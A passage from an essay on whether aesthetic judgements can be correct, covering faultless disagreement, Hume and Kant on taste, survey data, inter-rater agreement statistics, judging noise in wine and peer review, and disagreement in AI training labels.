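The proof would work for any other subject too, so if it is sound, no disagreement is faultless. Anyone unwilling to accept that either Nora or Tom is wrong can deny that they really disagree, or question what the proof assumes about truth.

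### What Nora might mean

**She is reporting a liking.** On this account, "B is more beautiful" means "I prefer B", and Tom's reply means that he doesn't. Both statements are true, which explains why neither person is at fault and why nobody would do research to settle the disagreement.

But then Nora and Tom would not be disagreeing. In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Lasersohn (2005) imagines John saying "I'm a doctor" and Mary replying "No, I'm not a doctor!" Her "No" is odd because her statement doesn't conflict with his. But if John says that the chili is tasty and Mary says "No, it isn't", she contradicts him.

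Kölbel adds a problem about changing one's mind. Suppose Nora rereads the letters on Wednesday and decides that A is more beautiful after all. She may well say that her verdict on Monday was false, although she did prefer B then. She couldn't consistently say this if her verdict had meant that she preferred B.

Nora may be reporting what some group likes, but Lasersohn objects that a survey won't convince Mary that a roller coaster is fun if she has ridden it and hated it. A man who enjoys cataloguing his paper clips can also call it fun while admitting that most people would hate it.

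**She is expressing an attitude.** On this view, called *expressivism*, Nora is doing something more like shouting "Whee!" on a roller coaster than stating a belief, so what she says is neither true nor false. This would also explain why it would be strange for her to call B beautiful and add that it left her cold.

Judgements of taste differ from exclamations. Lasersohn points out that "That's not true!" is a normal reply to "This is fun" and a bizarre reply to "Whee!" A judgement of taste, unlike a shout, can also be the conclusion of an argument. For example, if a roller coaster is fun provided that it has a loop, and it has a loop, then it is fun.

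Some expressivists have tried to develop a logic for attitudes, so that "B is beautiful" and "B is not beautiful" can contradict each other. Kölbel replies that we could then repeat the proof without the word "true", using the premise that it is a mistake to judge B beautiful if it isn't. A. J. Ayer avoided this by holding that nobody can dispute about questions of value, but on that view Nora and Tom are again not disagreeing.

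**Her claim is true relative to her taste.** Lasersohn and Kölbel both think that Nora and Tom contradict each other and are both right. Philosophers already treat the truth of some claims as relative to something. "It is raining", for example, can be true at one time and false at another. Lasersohn adds a *judge*, the person whose taste counts. "The Giant Dipper is fun", said of a roller coaster in Santa Cruz, could then be true relative to Mary and false relative to John. He defines contradiction as follows:

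Two claims contradict each other if and only if they are never both true relative to the same judge, time and possible world.

"The Giant Dipper is fun" and "The Giant Dipper is not fun" pass this test, because both cannot be true for the same judge. But Mary can truly say the first and John the second. Kölbel therefore changes the fourth line of the proof to say that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true *from one's own perspective*. People can still be mistaken about taste under this version, since a man who finds anchovies disgusting would be wrong to believe that they are tasty.

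According to Lasersohn, people usually assess such claims by their own taste, but they can also adopt someone else's. A father who says that the merry-go-round was fun but the water slide was too scary may be speaking from his two-year-old's perspective. John MacFarlane proposed that the truth of claims about the future depends partly on the context in which someone assesses them, and he later extended the idea to taste. On that view, Nora can assess Monday's remark by her taste on Wednesday and correctly call it false.

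It is less clear why Nora and Tom should bother to contradict each other. The philosopher Huw Price argues that disagreement is useful because people assume that one side must be wrong, which gives them a reason to compare evidence. Kölbel replies that we can make this assumption only about some subjects. We make it about the number of chairs in a room, but a teacher will let a child believe that chocolate ice cream is delicious, whatever the teacher thinks. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that disagreements of the relativist's kind never rationally require either side to reconsider. If so, Nora can agree that Tom's "No" is true by his taste and keep her own view, much as she could if he had only reported what he likes.

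**There is a real standard, and one side is wrong.** People who hold this view accept the proof. They can also explain why critics argue and why people think they can improve their taste. Kölbel objects that the view doesn't explain why we treat a dispute about whether sardines are tasty so differently from one about how many people are in a room.

One reply is that people can be blameless and still be wrong. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that in some of these cases one person believes something false, although both form their beliefs properly. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, also argues that the sort of faultless disagreement we have about taste is compatible with realism. Blameless error is easy to understand in other settings. For example, a fundraiser can have good evidence that A will bring in more gifts and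 be wrong because, by chance, B brings in more.

She was missing some evidence, though, because the gifts hadn't arrived yet, whereas Nora and Tom have both letters in front of them. Kölbel finds it puzzling that two people could overlook nothing, reason perfectly and still reach opposite conclusions, one of them false. A realist therefore needs to say what Nora or Tom could have missed.

*The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used such disagreements as evidence both for and against several of these accounts, which is a reason not to expect too much from them. They are good evidence about how people use words like "tasty", but people could talk as if there were a standard when there isn't one.

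### Hume's true judges

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume explains in detail what a reader could have missed. He begins with the case against a standard, which is that a thousand different feelings about one object can all be right because feelings, unlike opinions, aren't about anything beyond themselves. Among a thousand different opinions on one matter, only one is true.

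Hume then observes that nobody applies this consistently. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. We remember that all tastes are equal only when the works are close in merit. (Hume thought it just as absurd to rank Bunyan with Addison. Many readers today would put Bunyan first, so confidence of this kind can be misplaced.)

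Since Hume thinks beauty exists only in the mind, his standard has to come from people's responses. He says that the rules of good writing are generalisations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. If readers really enjoyed the features of Ariosto's poems that critics call faults, those features wouldn't be faults and the critics' rules would be wrong. Beauty is therefore response-dependent, but only the responses of people in a fit state to judge count. Hume points out that we don't ask a man with a fever to judge flavours, and that we take a thing's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight.

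A story from *Don Quixote* illustrates how some people may be better judges than others. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The key shows that the kinsmen noticed something the others missed. It doesn't show that the rest of the wine was good, or that a hint of leather makes wine worse. Another drinker might detect the leather just as easily and enjoy it. Hume's equivalent of the key is a general principle of good writing. If a critic can't feel a blemish, we can show him a principle that his own reactions to other works confirm, and then show that it applies to the work in question. This would be a strong argument against an inconsistent critic, but not against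 one who has never minded that sort of blemish.

Hume lists five marks of a true judge:

- Delicacy, or the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture.
- Practice in judging a particular art.
- Experience of comparing different kinds and degrees of beauty.
- Freedom from prejudice, which includes adopting the point of view of the audience for whom the author wrote.
- Good sense, which the judge needs to understand how the parts of a work fit together and whether they suit its purpose.

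The last mark involves judging a work by how well it achieves its goal. Hume says that the goal of eloquence is to persuade, of history to instruct and of poetry to please. He concludes that the joint verdict of people with all five marks is "the true standard of taste and beauty".

Hume then makes an exception for differences of temperament, and for the manners of different ages and countries. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One reader likes concise writing and another likes ornamented writing. Hume says there is no standard for deciding between such preferences, and that a critic goes wrong only if he condemns every style except the one he prefers.

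Hume believes in a standard, but he also seems to accept that some disagreements are faultless. Nora and Tom could both be true judges, one with a taste for ornament and the other for simplicity. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict of true judges is the standard because it includes these faultless differences, not because the judges converge. If that is right, true judges might agree that both letters are good and that a third is dreadful, without ranking A against B.

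### Does Hume argue in a circle?

Hume holds that good writing is what true judges approve of. This would be circular if true judges were simply the people who approve of good writing. Hume anticipates this problem and replies that whether someone has the five marks of a true judge is a question of fact.

Some of the marks seem easy to check without knowing which letters are good. The charity could make small changes to a letter and see who notices them. It could remove the writers' names to reduce prejudice. Practice and comparison are harder to check, because we have to say which works a judge should have studied. If we answer "the good ones", our reasoning is circular again.

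In a blog post, Searle (2017; not the philosopher John Searle) reports that Peter Kivy, a philosopher of art, considered two of Hume's five marks of a good critic, practice and comparison, to be circular. Kivy thought the other three, delicacy, lack of prejudice and good sense, were enough to break the circle. Searle worries that this leaves critics relying on those three, when nobody becomes an expert without practice and comparison. But Kivy can allow that critics also need practice and comparison, as long as we can first pick out candidates by the other three marks. Searle also reports James Grant's reply that Hume wasn't asking how we can know which works are good, since he thought people largely agreed about that.

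Hume suggests another way to identify good judges when he writes that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases readers in Paris and London, whereas a bad poet's fame never lasts. We could pick out good works by how long people have admired them, use those works to find good judges, and then ask those judges about new works.

This isn't circular, but lasting fame may be weaker evidence than Hume supposed. He says that people of taste spread their admiration to others, and each convert makes new converts. In the Music Lab experiment too, songs could become more popular because they were already popular. Homer's admirers have been reading and teaching one another for centuries, so we can't count their verdicts as independent.

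Even if we can identify the true judges, Tom may ask why he should care what they enjoy. Hume answers that a delicate taste is a source of the finest and most innocent pleasures. This could give Tom a reason to practise, if practice would make him enjoy reading more, but it doesn't show that his present verdict is false.

### Kant's demand for agreement

Hume leaves readers free to differ about Ovid and Tacitus. Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), thought that a judgement of beauty demands more agreement than this. He had read Hume's essays, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes their influence on the book as clear.

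Kant contrasts the beautiful with the merely agreeable. Someone who calls Canary wine agreeable won't mind being corrected to say that it is agreeable *to her*. But someone who calls a flower beautiful, Kant says, claims that it should delight everyone. The flower's smell doesn't support such a claim, because one person revels in it and another gets a headache.

Nora claims that Tom *ought* to find B beautiful, and she thinks less of his taste if he doesn't. She isn't predicting that he will, as she might if he usually shared her opinions. Kant contrasts this with a host who knows how to please all his guests. The host relies on rules about what people generally enjoy, and such rules can have exceptions.

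Yet Nora can't prove that B is beautiful. She can point out its short sentences and the way its last line echoes the first, and Tom can agree that they are there but still feel nothing. Her judgement rests on a feeling of pleasure, so no argument can establish it for someone who doesn't have the feeling. Kant calls this combination of a feeling and a demand for agreement "subjective universality".

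He thinks Nora can be entitled to make the demand because pleasure in beauty comes from the free play of mental faculties that everyone shares, not from anyone's private wants. She can therefore check herself by asking why she likes B. If it's because her brother wrote it or because it mentions her home town, she isn't entitled to expect Tom to like it too.

But people can have the same faculties and respond differently to the same letter. Everyone can taste Canary wine, yet Kant doesn't conclude that everyone ought to enjoy it. Nora may also like B for private reasons she hasn't noticed, and since nobody can prove a judgement of beauty, she can't be sure she is entitled to demand agreement.

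### What people in 19 countries think

Many philosophers have followed Hume and Kant in assuming that common sense treats some judgements of beauty as correct and others as incorrect. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, tested this on 2,392 people in 19 countries. Participants described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who said he did not find it beautiful at all. They chose one of three descriptions of the situation and said how certain they were.

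| Answer | Share | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One of you is correct and the other is not | 7% | 79% |
| Both of you are correct | 41% | 87% |
| Neither is correct, and it makes no sense to talk about correctness here | 52% | 91% |

The first answer was the least popular in every region, although its share ranged from about 5 percent in Europe to 22 percent in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more on the other two answers. In East Asia, 54 percent said both people were correct, while in South America 69 percent said it made no sense to talk about correctness.

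The question was about what each person *finds* beautiful, and two people can both be correct about that. Cova and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 214 Americans. Some imagined saying "I find this painting very beautiful" and others "I think that this tower is round", and in both cases someone nearby disagreed. For the painting, 13 percent said one person was correct, compared with 70 percent for the tower. The painting figure rose to 23 percent in another follow-up, where the speaker said outright that the painting was beautiful. The original wording probably exaggerated the result somewhat, but most people still didn't think one side was correct.

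The main study also didn't test Hume's best example, which is whether Ogilby was as good a writer as Milton. Participants imagined one person who disagreed about one beautiful thing, so they never compared two works or writers. The results count more clearly against Kant than against Hume, because Kant thought that we demand agreement whenever we call something beautiful.

People argue about films and distinguish good taste from bad, so they might also believe in a standard without saying so. Cova and colleagues offer other explanations for these behaviours. A person who argues for a painting may be pointing out features in the hope that someone else will come to see it as she does. And people who say that someone has good taste may be admiring the character or intelligence that his preferences reveal.

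These results weaken the argument that a real standard of taste best explains what everyone already believes. They can't show that there is no standard, because most people could be wrong about whether one exists.

### Two ways to turn taste into fact

If the charity has to choose the more beautiful letter, it can replace the question with one that has a factual answer, such as how many people in some group find each letter more beautiful. Suppose it surveys its 200 regular volunteers, and 116 choose A and 84 choose B. That result is a matter of fact, like the tally of fundraisers' ratings.

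The 84 who chose B have made no mistake about the letters, and learning that they are in a minority gives them no obvious reason to enjoy B less. The result also depends on who is in the group and how the charity counts their answers. If the 116 who chose A only slightly prefer it, while the 84 love B and can't stand A, B may have the higher average rating. A survey is still a sensible way to choose pictures for the volunteers' calendar, because the aim there is to please the volunteers.

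Instead, the charity could ask which letter qualified judges would approve of. It might choose five published poets, hide the writers' names, and have each poet read both letters twice. If four prefer B, it is a fact that this panel favours B, even though most of the volunteers favour A. Nora and Tom can accept both results and still disagree.

Here the charity's taste or purpose affects whom it considers qualified. Five editors who specialise in plain English might have chosen A. The panel also answers a slightly different question from Nora's. Lasersohn notes that people may defer to a connoisseur about the *quality* of a wine, but would not usually call a wine they dislike tasty because an expert did. Hume would say that asking qualified judges doesn't change the question, provided that they are true judges, because their joint verdict is what makes a work beautiful. Someone who thinks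 that Nora is expressing an attitude or reporting a liking would treat the poets' verdict as the tastes of five more people.

### A clumsy sentence, a corked wine and a joke

Many everyday verdicts combine a matter of fact with a matter of taste. Suppose Tom calls this sentence clumsy: "The shelter the council the charity sued closed has reopened." It is grammatical, but most readers will probably have to reread it to work out who closed what. Someone could time readers and count how many misunderstand it, so if Tom means that the sentence is hard to follow, his verdict is objective.

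Suppose Tom also calls this sentence clumsy: "Give today, so that today gives way to a better day." Nobody will misunderstand it. Tom finds the repetition ugly and Nora likes its rhythm, and timing how long people take to read the sentence won't settle their disagreement. An editor who deletes both sentences as "clumsy" could test her reason for deleting the first, but her reason for deleting the second may only be her own taste.

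Whether a wine is corked is a matter of fact, even for people who can't smell anything wrong. A contaminated cork makes the wine smell musty, and a laboratory can measure the compound that is usually responsible. How many drinkers dislike the smell is also a matter of fact. A drinker who enjoys the wine isn't mistaken in finding it tasty, but would be mistaken to deny that it was corked, or to buy a case of it expecting the other bottles to taste the same. A waiter can be right to call the bottle faulty by the standards of the trade, even if the drinker likes it.

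An audience's laughter at a joke is a fact, and if the comedian's goal was to make that audience laugh, the joke succeeded. The same joke might fail with another audience. Hume remarks that comedy doesn't transfer easily from one age or nation to another, and that his French and English contemporaries didn't enjoy a play by Terence in which the woman at the centre of the plot never appears on stage.

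A critic who says "They laughed, but it wasn't funny" could mean several things. She may think the audience laughed out of politeness or drunkenness, or that no other audience would laugh. Those are factual claims, and the comedian can answer them by telling the joke to other people. She may mean that the audience ought not to have laughed. Cova and colleagues observe that many people consider it bad taste to enjoy a racist joke because of what the enjoyment may reveal about a person, not because such a joke can't be funny. Or she may mean only that the joke didn't amuse her, in which case learning that other audiences laughed would give her no reason to take it back.

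## What disagreement between judges shows

Nora and Tom disagree about which letter is more beautiful, and perhaps neither is mistaken. Most of the fundraising managers agreed about which appeal would draw more donors but were wrong. Yet people usually test whether a judgement is objective by asking several judges and seeing whether they agree. Researchers often summarise the result as a single figure for *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which different judges give the same items the same verdicts.

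### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two editors sort the same 100 pieces of writing into good and bad. Each calls 80 good. They agree that 70 are good and 10 are bad, and disagree on the other 20, so their raw agreement is 0.80.

That sounds high, but two people who call most things good will often agree by accident. If each editor had picked 80 pieces at random, both would call a given piece good with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would call it bad with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They would agree on 68 percent of the pieces without reading any of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement the judges achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

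κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so two pairs of editors can disagree equally often and get quite different kappas. If each editor had called 50 pieces good, and the two had agreed on 40 good and 40 bad, their raw agreement would again be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60.

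You can't tell from kappa whether either judge is right. Two editors who call a piece good whenever it has fewer than 300 words will have a kappa of 1, even if the pieces are dull. If a fundraiser always knows which letters will reach their target and a colleague guesses by tossing a coin, their kappa will be about 0, even though every letter has a right answer and the fundraiser knows it. You also can't tell from kappa why the editors disagreed about those 20 pieces. It would be 0.375 whether one of them was careless or they had different ideas of what "good" meant.

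### Four reasons to disagree

We can learn from a disagreement between judges only if we find out what caused it. It has at least four possible causes, and each has a test.

| Source | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Tom skimmed the second page | Have the same judge rate the letter again |
| A vague standard | Nora calls a letter short if it fits on one page, Tom if it has under 150 words | State the standard more exactly |
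| Different goals | Nora wants gifts and Tom wants to keep subscribers | Name the goal |
| Different tastes | Nora likes ornament and Tom doesn't | Reveal the outcome |

If Nora and Tom start to agree once somebody names the goal, they probably had different goals in mind. A difference in taste should remain even after they learn how much each letter raised.

Having a judge rate the same outputs again catches slips from tiredness, mood or haste, but not a mistake the judge makes every time. A manager who firmly believed that the credit letter would draw more donors would have said so again a week later. To catch that mistake, someone has to post the letters and show him the result.

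When people apply their own standards inconsistently, their disagreement can look deeper than it is. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, give an approximate formula for the correlation between two people's judgements of the same cases. It multiplies how similar their policies are by how consistently each person applies their own. In one study they describe, 16 insurance agency managers judged 200 job candidates, and their consistency ranged from .45 to .70. If two managers at the ends of this range had identical policies, their judgements would still correlate at only about .45 × .70, or .32. Each would probably suspect the other of odd priorities. Doherty and colleagues quote the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, who thought that people often blame such disagreements on sinister motives.

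A vague standard is easiest to see with something we can weigh. In *Supergrading*, Morreau (2019) imagines two people at a fair sorting oxen into heavy and light. One draws the line at 1,000 kilos and the other at 500. The first calls a 700-kilo ox light and the second calls it heavy, and both are accurate by their own standards. If they agree to draw the line at 800 kilos, they no longer disagree about the ox.

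This remedy can change what the judges assess, though. If a charity tells its editors that a letter is clear when its sentences average under 20 words, the editors will agree about which letters are clear, but only because they are judging sentence length instead of clarity.

People are poor at saying what they are weighing up when they make a judgment. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which university staff assigned salaries to descriptions of anonymous colleagues. The researchers used statistics to estimate how much weight each person had given each feature, and 40 of the judges also said what weights they thought they were using. For all 40, the estimated weights predicted the person's other decisions better than the stated weights did. In a re-enactment of the negotiations over a 1971 strike at Dow Chemical, the negotiators were confident that they understood what their counterparts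 wanted, but they were wrong. So if Tom says he cares mainly about subscribers, it is worth checking which letters he picks.

People do better at recognising their priorities than at describing them. In another study, researchers inferred how much weight each of 40 accounting students gave to different features of job offers. Eleven of the students later tried to pick out their own set of weights from all 40, and seven succeeded.

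### The parts of a rating

When judges give scores, statistics can do some of this work. A score has four parts besides the overall average:

rating = average + item + judge + item-by-judge + error

The item part is how much better or worse than average this letter does with judges in general. The judge part is how generous this judge is in general. The item-by-judge part is how much this judge likes this letter beyond what the first two parts predict. The error part is whatever would change if she rated the letter again.

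Suppose the average rating of all the charity's letters is 5 out of 10. Letter B averages 6, which is 1 point above that, and Nora's ratings average 5.5, which is half a point above. We would expect her to give B 5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5, but she gives it 8. The extra 1.5 points could come from a lasting fondness for B or from a good mood that day.

One rating can't separate these, because both belong to the same judge and the same letter. A second rating can. Nora's fondness for B is the same on both days, and so are the letter and her general generosity, so any difference between her two scores must come from error. The difference contains two lots of error, one from each day, so its variance is twice the error variance. If the leftover variance across all judges and letters is 3, and the average squared difference between first and second ratings is 2, then error accounts for 1 and stable individual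 preference for the other 2. (If judges remember their first score and repeat it, this will underestimate error.)

The item-by-judge part is usually called private taste, and the item part shared taste. Those names suit questions of taste, but if the judges are predicting how many people will respond to each letter, a judge's stable deviation could be a mistake, and the shared part could be a mistake that everyone makes. Repeat ratings can show which parts of the judgments are stable, but not whether those parts reflect preferences or false beliefs.

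### Faces, paintings and wine

*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) used repeat ratings to study physical attractiveness. Many psychologists had concluded that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, because the average ratings from one group of judges closely matched those from another. Hönekopp points out that averages can match even when individuals barely agree. If 80 judges' ratings correlate with one another at 0.10, the reliability of their average rating is 80 × 0.10 / (1 + 79 × 0.10), or about 0.90.

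In his first experiment, about thirty people rated 77 photographed faces from 1 to 7, and did so again a week later. The reliability of the average ratings was .95, but the ratings of two individual judges correlated at only about .40. The variance divided as follows:

| Part | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Face (shared taste) | 34% |
| Face-by-judge (private taste) | 33% |
| Judge | 13% |
| Error | 18% |

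Most of the rest came from individual judges becoming more or less generous between the two sessions. Private and shared taste mattered about equally, and two further experiments gave similar results. If Hönekopp had collected only one set of ratings, 51 percent of the variance would have been a mix of private taste and error that he could not separate.

Differences between judges' average scores are hard to interpret. Someone who gives every face a low score may be using the scale differently, or may like the faces less. Hönekopp found that judges who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces for longer, which suggests that scores differ partly because some judges like the faces more than others do.

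How much people seem to agree also depends heavily on what they are judging. When Hönekopp reanalysed his data using only the half of the faces with middling average ratings, private taste accounted for 84 percent of the lasting preferences about particular faces, compared with 35 percent when he used only the top and bottom quarters. The amount of private taste was nearly the same in both analyses, but the faces in the second differed more in general appeal. Hume made the same observation about poets, saying that we treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit. A charity whose editors can't agree on A or B may have two decent letters, and the editors might agree at once that a dreadful third letter was worse.

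How much judgments of beauty depend on private taste varies with the kind of object, so no single figure covers them all. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues asked 95 women to rate 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks, and found that private taste played a much larger part in the ratings of the art. Even where taste is mostly shared, the judges in the minority have made no obvious mistake, and neither did the volunteers who preferred letter B.

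Wine competitions award medals on the assumption that judges' scores measure something about the wine. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel tasted 30 wines without knowing that three were poured from the same bottle. About 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine scores that ranged from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

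Letting only the reliable 10 percent do the judging probably wouldn't help. Hodgson later told The Observer that judges who were consistent one year "were ordinary the next year" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Judging and whining about the judging of wine*, 2013). We would expect this if their consistency was mostly luck. If each of 70 judges had the same 10 percent chance of being consistent each year, about seven would be consistent in any year, and probably no more than one of those seven would be consistent again the next.

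A difference in taste between judges can't explain why one judge gives the same wine three different scores. Each score could still accurately reflect how much she enjoyed the wine at the time, since she may have liked the second glass more than the first after tasting a dozen other wines. But someone who buys a bottle because of its gold medal wants to know about the wine, and he can't learn much about it from scores that depend on when the judge tasted it.

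### Papers that two committees reviewed

Scientific papers seem a more promising case, because reviewers can give reasons and some of the reasons are factual. In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, each of which made its own decision. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the experiment and returned to it seven years later. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report these decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

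| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74 percent. Since both rejected most of what they read, chance would have produced agreement on 61 percent, so kappa is about 0.33. Each committee accepted only half of the papers that the other accepted. Because each accepted just over 40 papers, Cortes and Lawrence think the true figure could be anywhere from about 38 to a little over 60 percent. But the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) again found that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

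Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance in scores into three parts, using about 6,000 ratings from the whole conference. They estimated a variance of 1.28 for the judgment that a paper's reviewers shared, 0.24 for differences in how generous reviewers were, and 1.27 for everything else. Setting generosity aside, the other two parts are almost equal, and Cortes and Lawrence conclude that half of the variation in scores was "subjective in origin".

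This goes further than their data allow. Each reviewer scored each paper once, so the 1.27 includes both lasting differences of opinion and error. For example, one reviewer may think theory matters more than experiments, while another was tired and missed a hole in the proof. In Hönekopp's study of faces, about a third of the equivalent mixture was error. The proportion for papers is unknown, because these reviewers weren't asked to score the same paper again after forgetting it. Some of the lasting differences could also be mistakes, for example if a reviewer has misunderstood a statistical method for years. It would be safer to conclude that half of the variation was not shared.

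Some of the disagreement may arise because reviewers value different qualities. The conference told reviewers to consider a paper's technical quality, clarity, originality and significance, but to give it a single score from 1 to 10. Two reviewers can agree on how original and how rigorous a paper is, yet score it 8 and 4 because one cares more about originality and the other about rigour. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score each quality separately and that the programme committee decide how to combine the scores. If reviewers then agreed much more on each quality than they had on the single score, we would know that they had been weighing the qualities differently.

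Cortes and Lawrence don't want reviewers to agree just for the sake of consistency. Two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would be perfectly consistent, but their decisions would be useless. If committees are going to make mistakes, Cortes and Lawrence would rather they made different ones, because a good but unusual paper that every committee misjudges in the same way will never be published.

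They counted how often each paper was cited over the next seven years to get some idea of whether the committees had chosen well. Among the 414 papers the conference accepted, reviewers' scores had a correlation of only .05 with citations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was .22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Like the wine judges, the reviewers seem to have judged bad work more reliably than good work.

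There are reasons not to judge the reviewers too harshly. Accepted papers had mostly high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the quantities hardly varies. Citations are also only a proxy for quality. Researchers may cite a paper because everyone else does, much as visitors to the Music Lab website downloaded songs that were already popular. The conference also didn't ask reviewers to predict citations in their main score. It asked separately whether each paper might have a major impact, and those answers correlated slightly more strongly with citations, at .16 among accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a stronger correlation, at .25. Cortes and Lawrence guess that reviewers feel confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use.

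The low correlation shows that a high score was poor evidence that an accepted paper would be influential. It doesn't show whether reviewers judged rigour well, and a high correlation wouldn't have shown that either.

### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of variation noise, which they define as "unwanted variability in judgments", and find it in courtrooms, hospitals and insurance offices. They place professional judgement between questions of computation, where any disagreement means that someone has made a mistake, and matters of taste, where nobody expects agreement.

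They also divide judgements into two kinds. According to *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, a *predictive* judgement has some sort of right answer, as a weather forecast does. An *evaluative* judgement measures the degree of something, such as how good a restaurant is, or settles a trade-off, such as choosing between job candidates with different strengths.

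For predictive judgements, there is a mathematical argument for reducing noise. If we square the errors and average them, the result is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is how far the average judgement is from the truth and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose five fundraisers predict that letter A will bring in 180, 200, 220, 240 and 260 gifts, and it brings in 200. Their average is 220, so the bias is 20. The squared noise is 800, and the mean squared error is 20² + 800 = 1,200. If all five had adopted the average, the error would have been only 400, even though the average was wrong and one of them had been exactly right.

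The formula treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which is often wrong. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of *Noise*, notes that the book concedes this, with the example of a lift manufacturer. Underestimating the maximum load costs the company money, but overestimating it could kill people.

Prospect's larger complaint is about evaluative judgements. The book acknowledges that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because the equation needs a true value. Yet one of the book's main examples is judges passing different sentences for similar crimes. Prospect asks what the judges are missing if there is no correct sentence.

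Variation between judges can be unwanted even if none of them is missing anything. Doherty and colleagues describe an American trucking regulator that discovered its fines for identical safety violations differed by region and investigator. A company fined twice as much as its competitor for the same violation can fairly complain that the agency treated like cases differently, even if neither fine is the correct one. Nobody is wronged in this way when two critics disagree about a film, and Kahneman and colleagues are happy for critics to differ.

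*Noise* distinguishes a person's inconsistency from one day to the next, which it calls occasion noise, from lasting differences between people, which it calls stable pattern noise. Doherty and colleagues object to the second label. They call these differences "judgment policy" and say that they often reflect honest differences of opinion that deserve examination. This seems right for Nora and Tom, and for reviewers who weigh originality differently. It seems less right for five fundraisers predicting gifts, where a lasting difference means that at least some of them are persistently wrong. Whether a stable disagreement counts as noise therefore depends on whether the question has a correct answer.

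The distinction between predictive and evaluative judgements is similar to the one between objective and subjective judgements, but not identical, because fixing the goal can turn an evaluative judgement into a predictive one. Choosing between job candidates is evaluative while the employer is still deciding how to weigh honesty against sales. Once he has decided, the choice depends on predicting how honest each candidate will be and how much each will sell.

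### Whether to keep disagreement in data

Many AI systems learn to classify texts from examples that people have labelled, for instance as offensive or harmless. Several people often label each example, and the developers then keep only the majority's answer. This practice assumes that each example has one true label, the *ground truth*, and ignores the possibility that several answers are plausible or that the question is subjective. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues against treating variation between labels as noise to minimise. Plank thinks the variation affects the data, the systems that learn from them and the tests used to evaluate those systems.

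A majority vote can mislead. Suppose 60 percent of people find each of 100 jokes funny. With enough voters, the majority will label every joke funny. A system that always answers "funny" will score 100 percent on a test that uses those labels, but it will agree with individual people only about 60 percent of the time on average. The score won't show that the system can't predict who will find which jokes funny. Romberg and colleagues want researchers to keep individual ratings of arguments for a similar reason.

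Recording disagreement between judges can help even when the question has a factual answer. If one of Morreau's two ox graders calls an ox "light" and the other calls it "heavy", the ox must weigh between 500 and 1,000 kilos. Neither verdict could establish this alone. The inference works only if each grader is accurate by their own standard.

Voting is also useful when the question is factual and each judge is right more often than not. Suppose five people independently check whether a letter gives the correct bank details, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. A developer who kept the minority's answers as a legitimate point of view would be teaching the system to reproduce careless mistakes. If each person is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 32 percent of the time, so a vote among people who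 share the fundraising managers' mistake would make matters worse.

Developers who keep judges' disagreement in their data can also find it hard to learn much from it. If three out of five people find a joke funny, the best estimate of the share in the wider population is 60 percent, but its standard error is about 22 points. Recruiting 100 people to judge each joke would reduce the error, but it would be expensive. Sometimes a single decision is also needed. A moderator has to either delete a comment or leave it up, although she might want to know that the vote was 3 to 2 before deleting it.

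*Position* (2026) is more radical than Plank. Its subtitle calls every ground truth "a human construction, not an objective truth". People construct the categories, just as they construct grades for apples, but a labeller can still give an apple the wrong grade.

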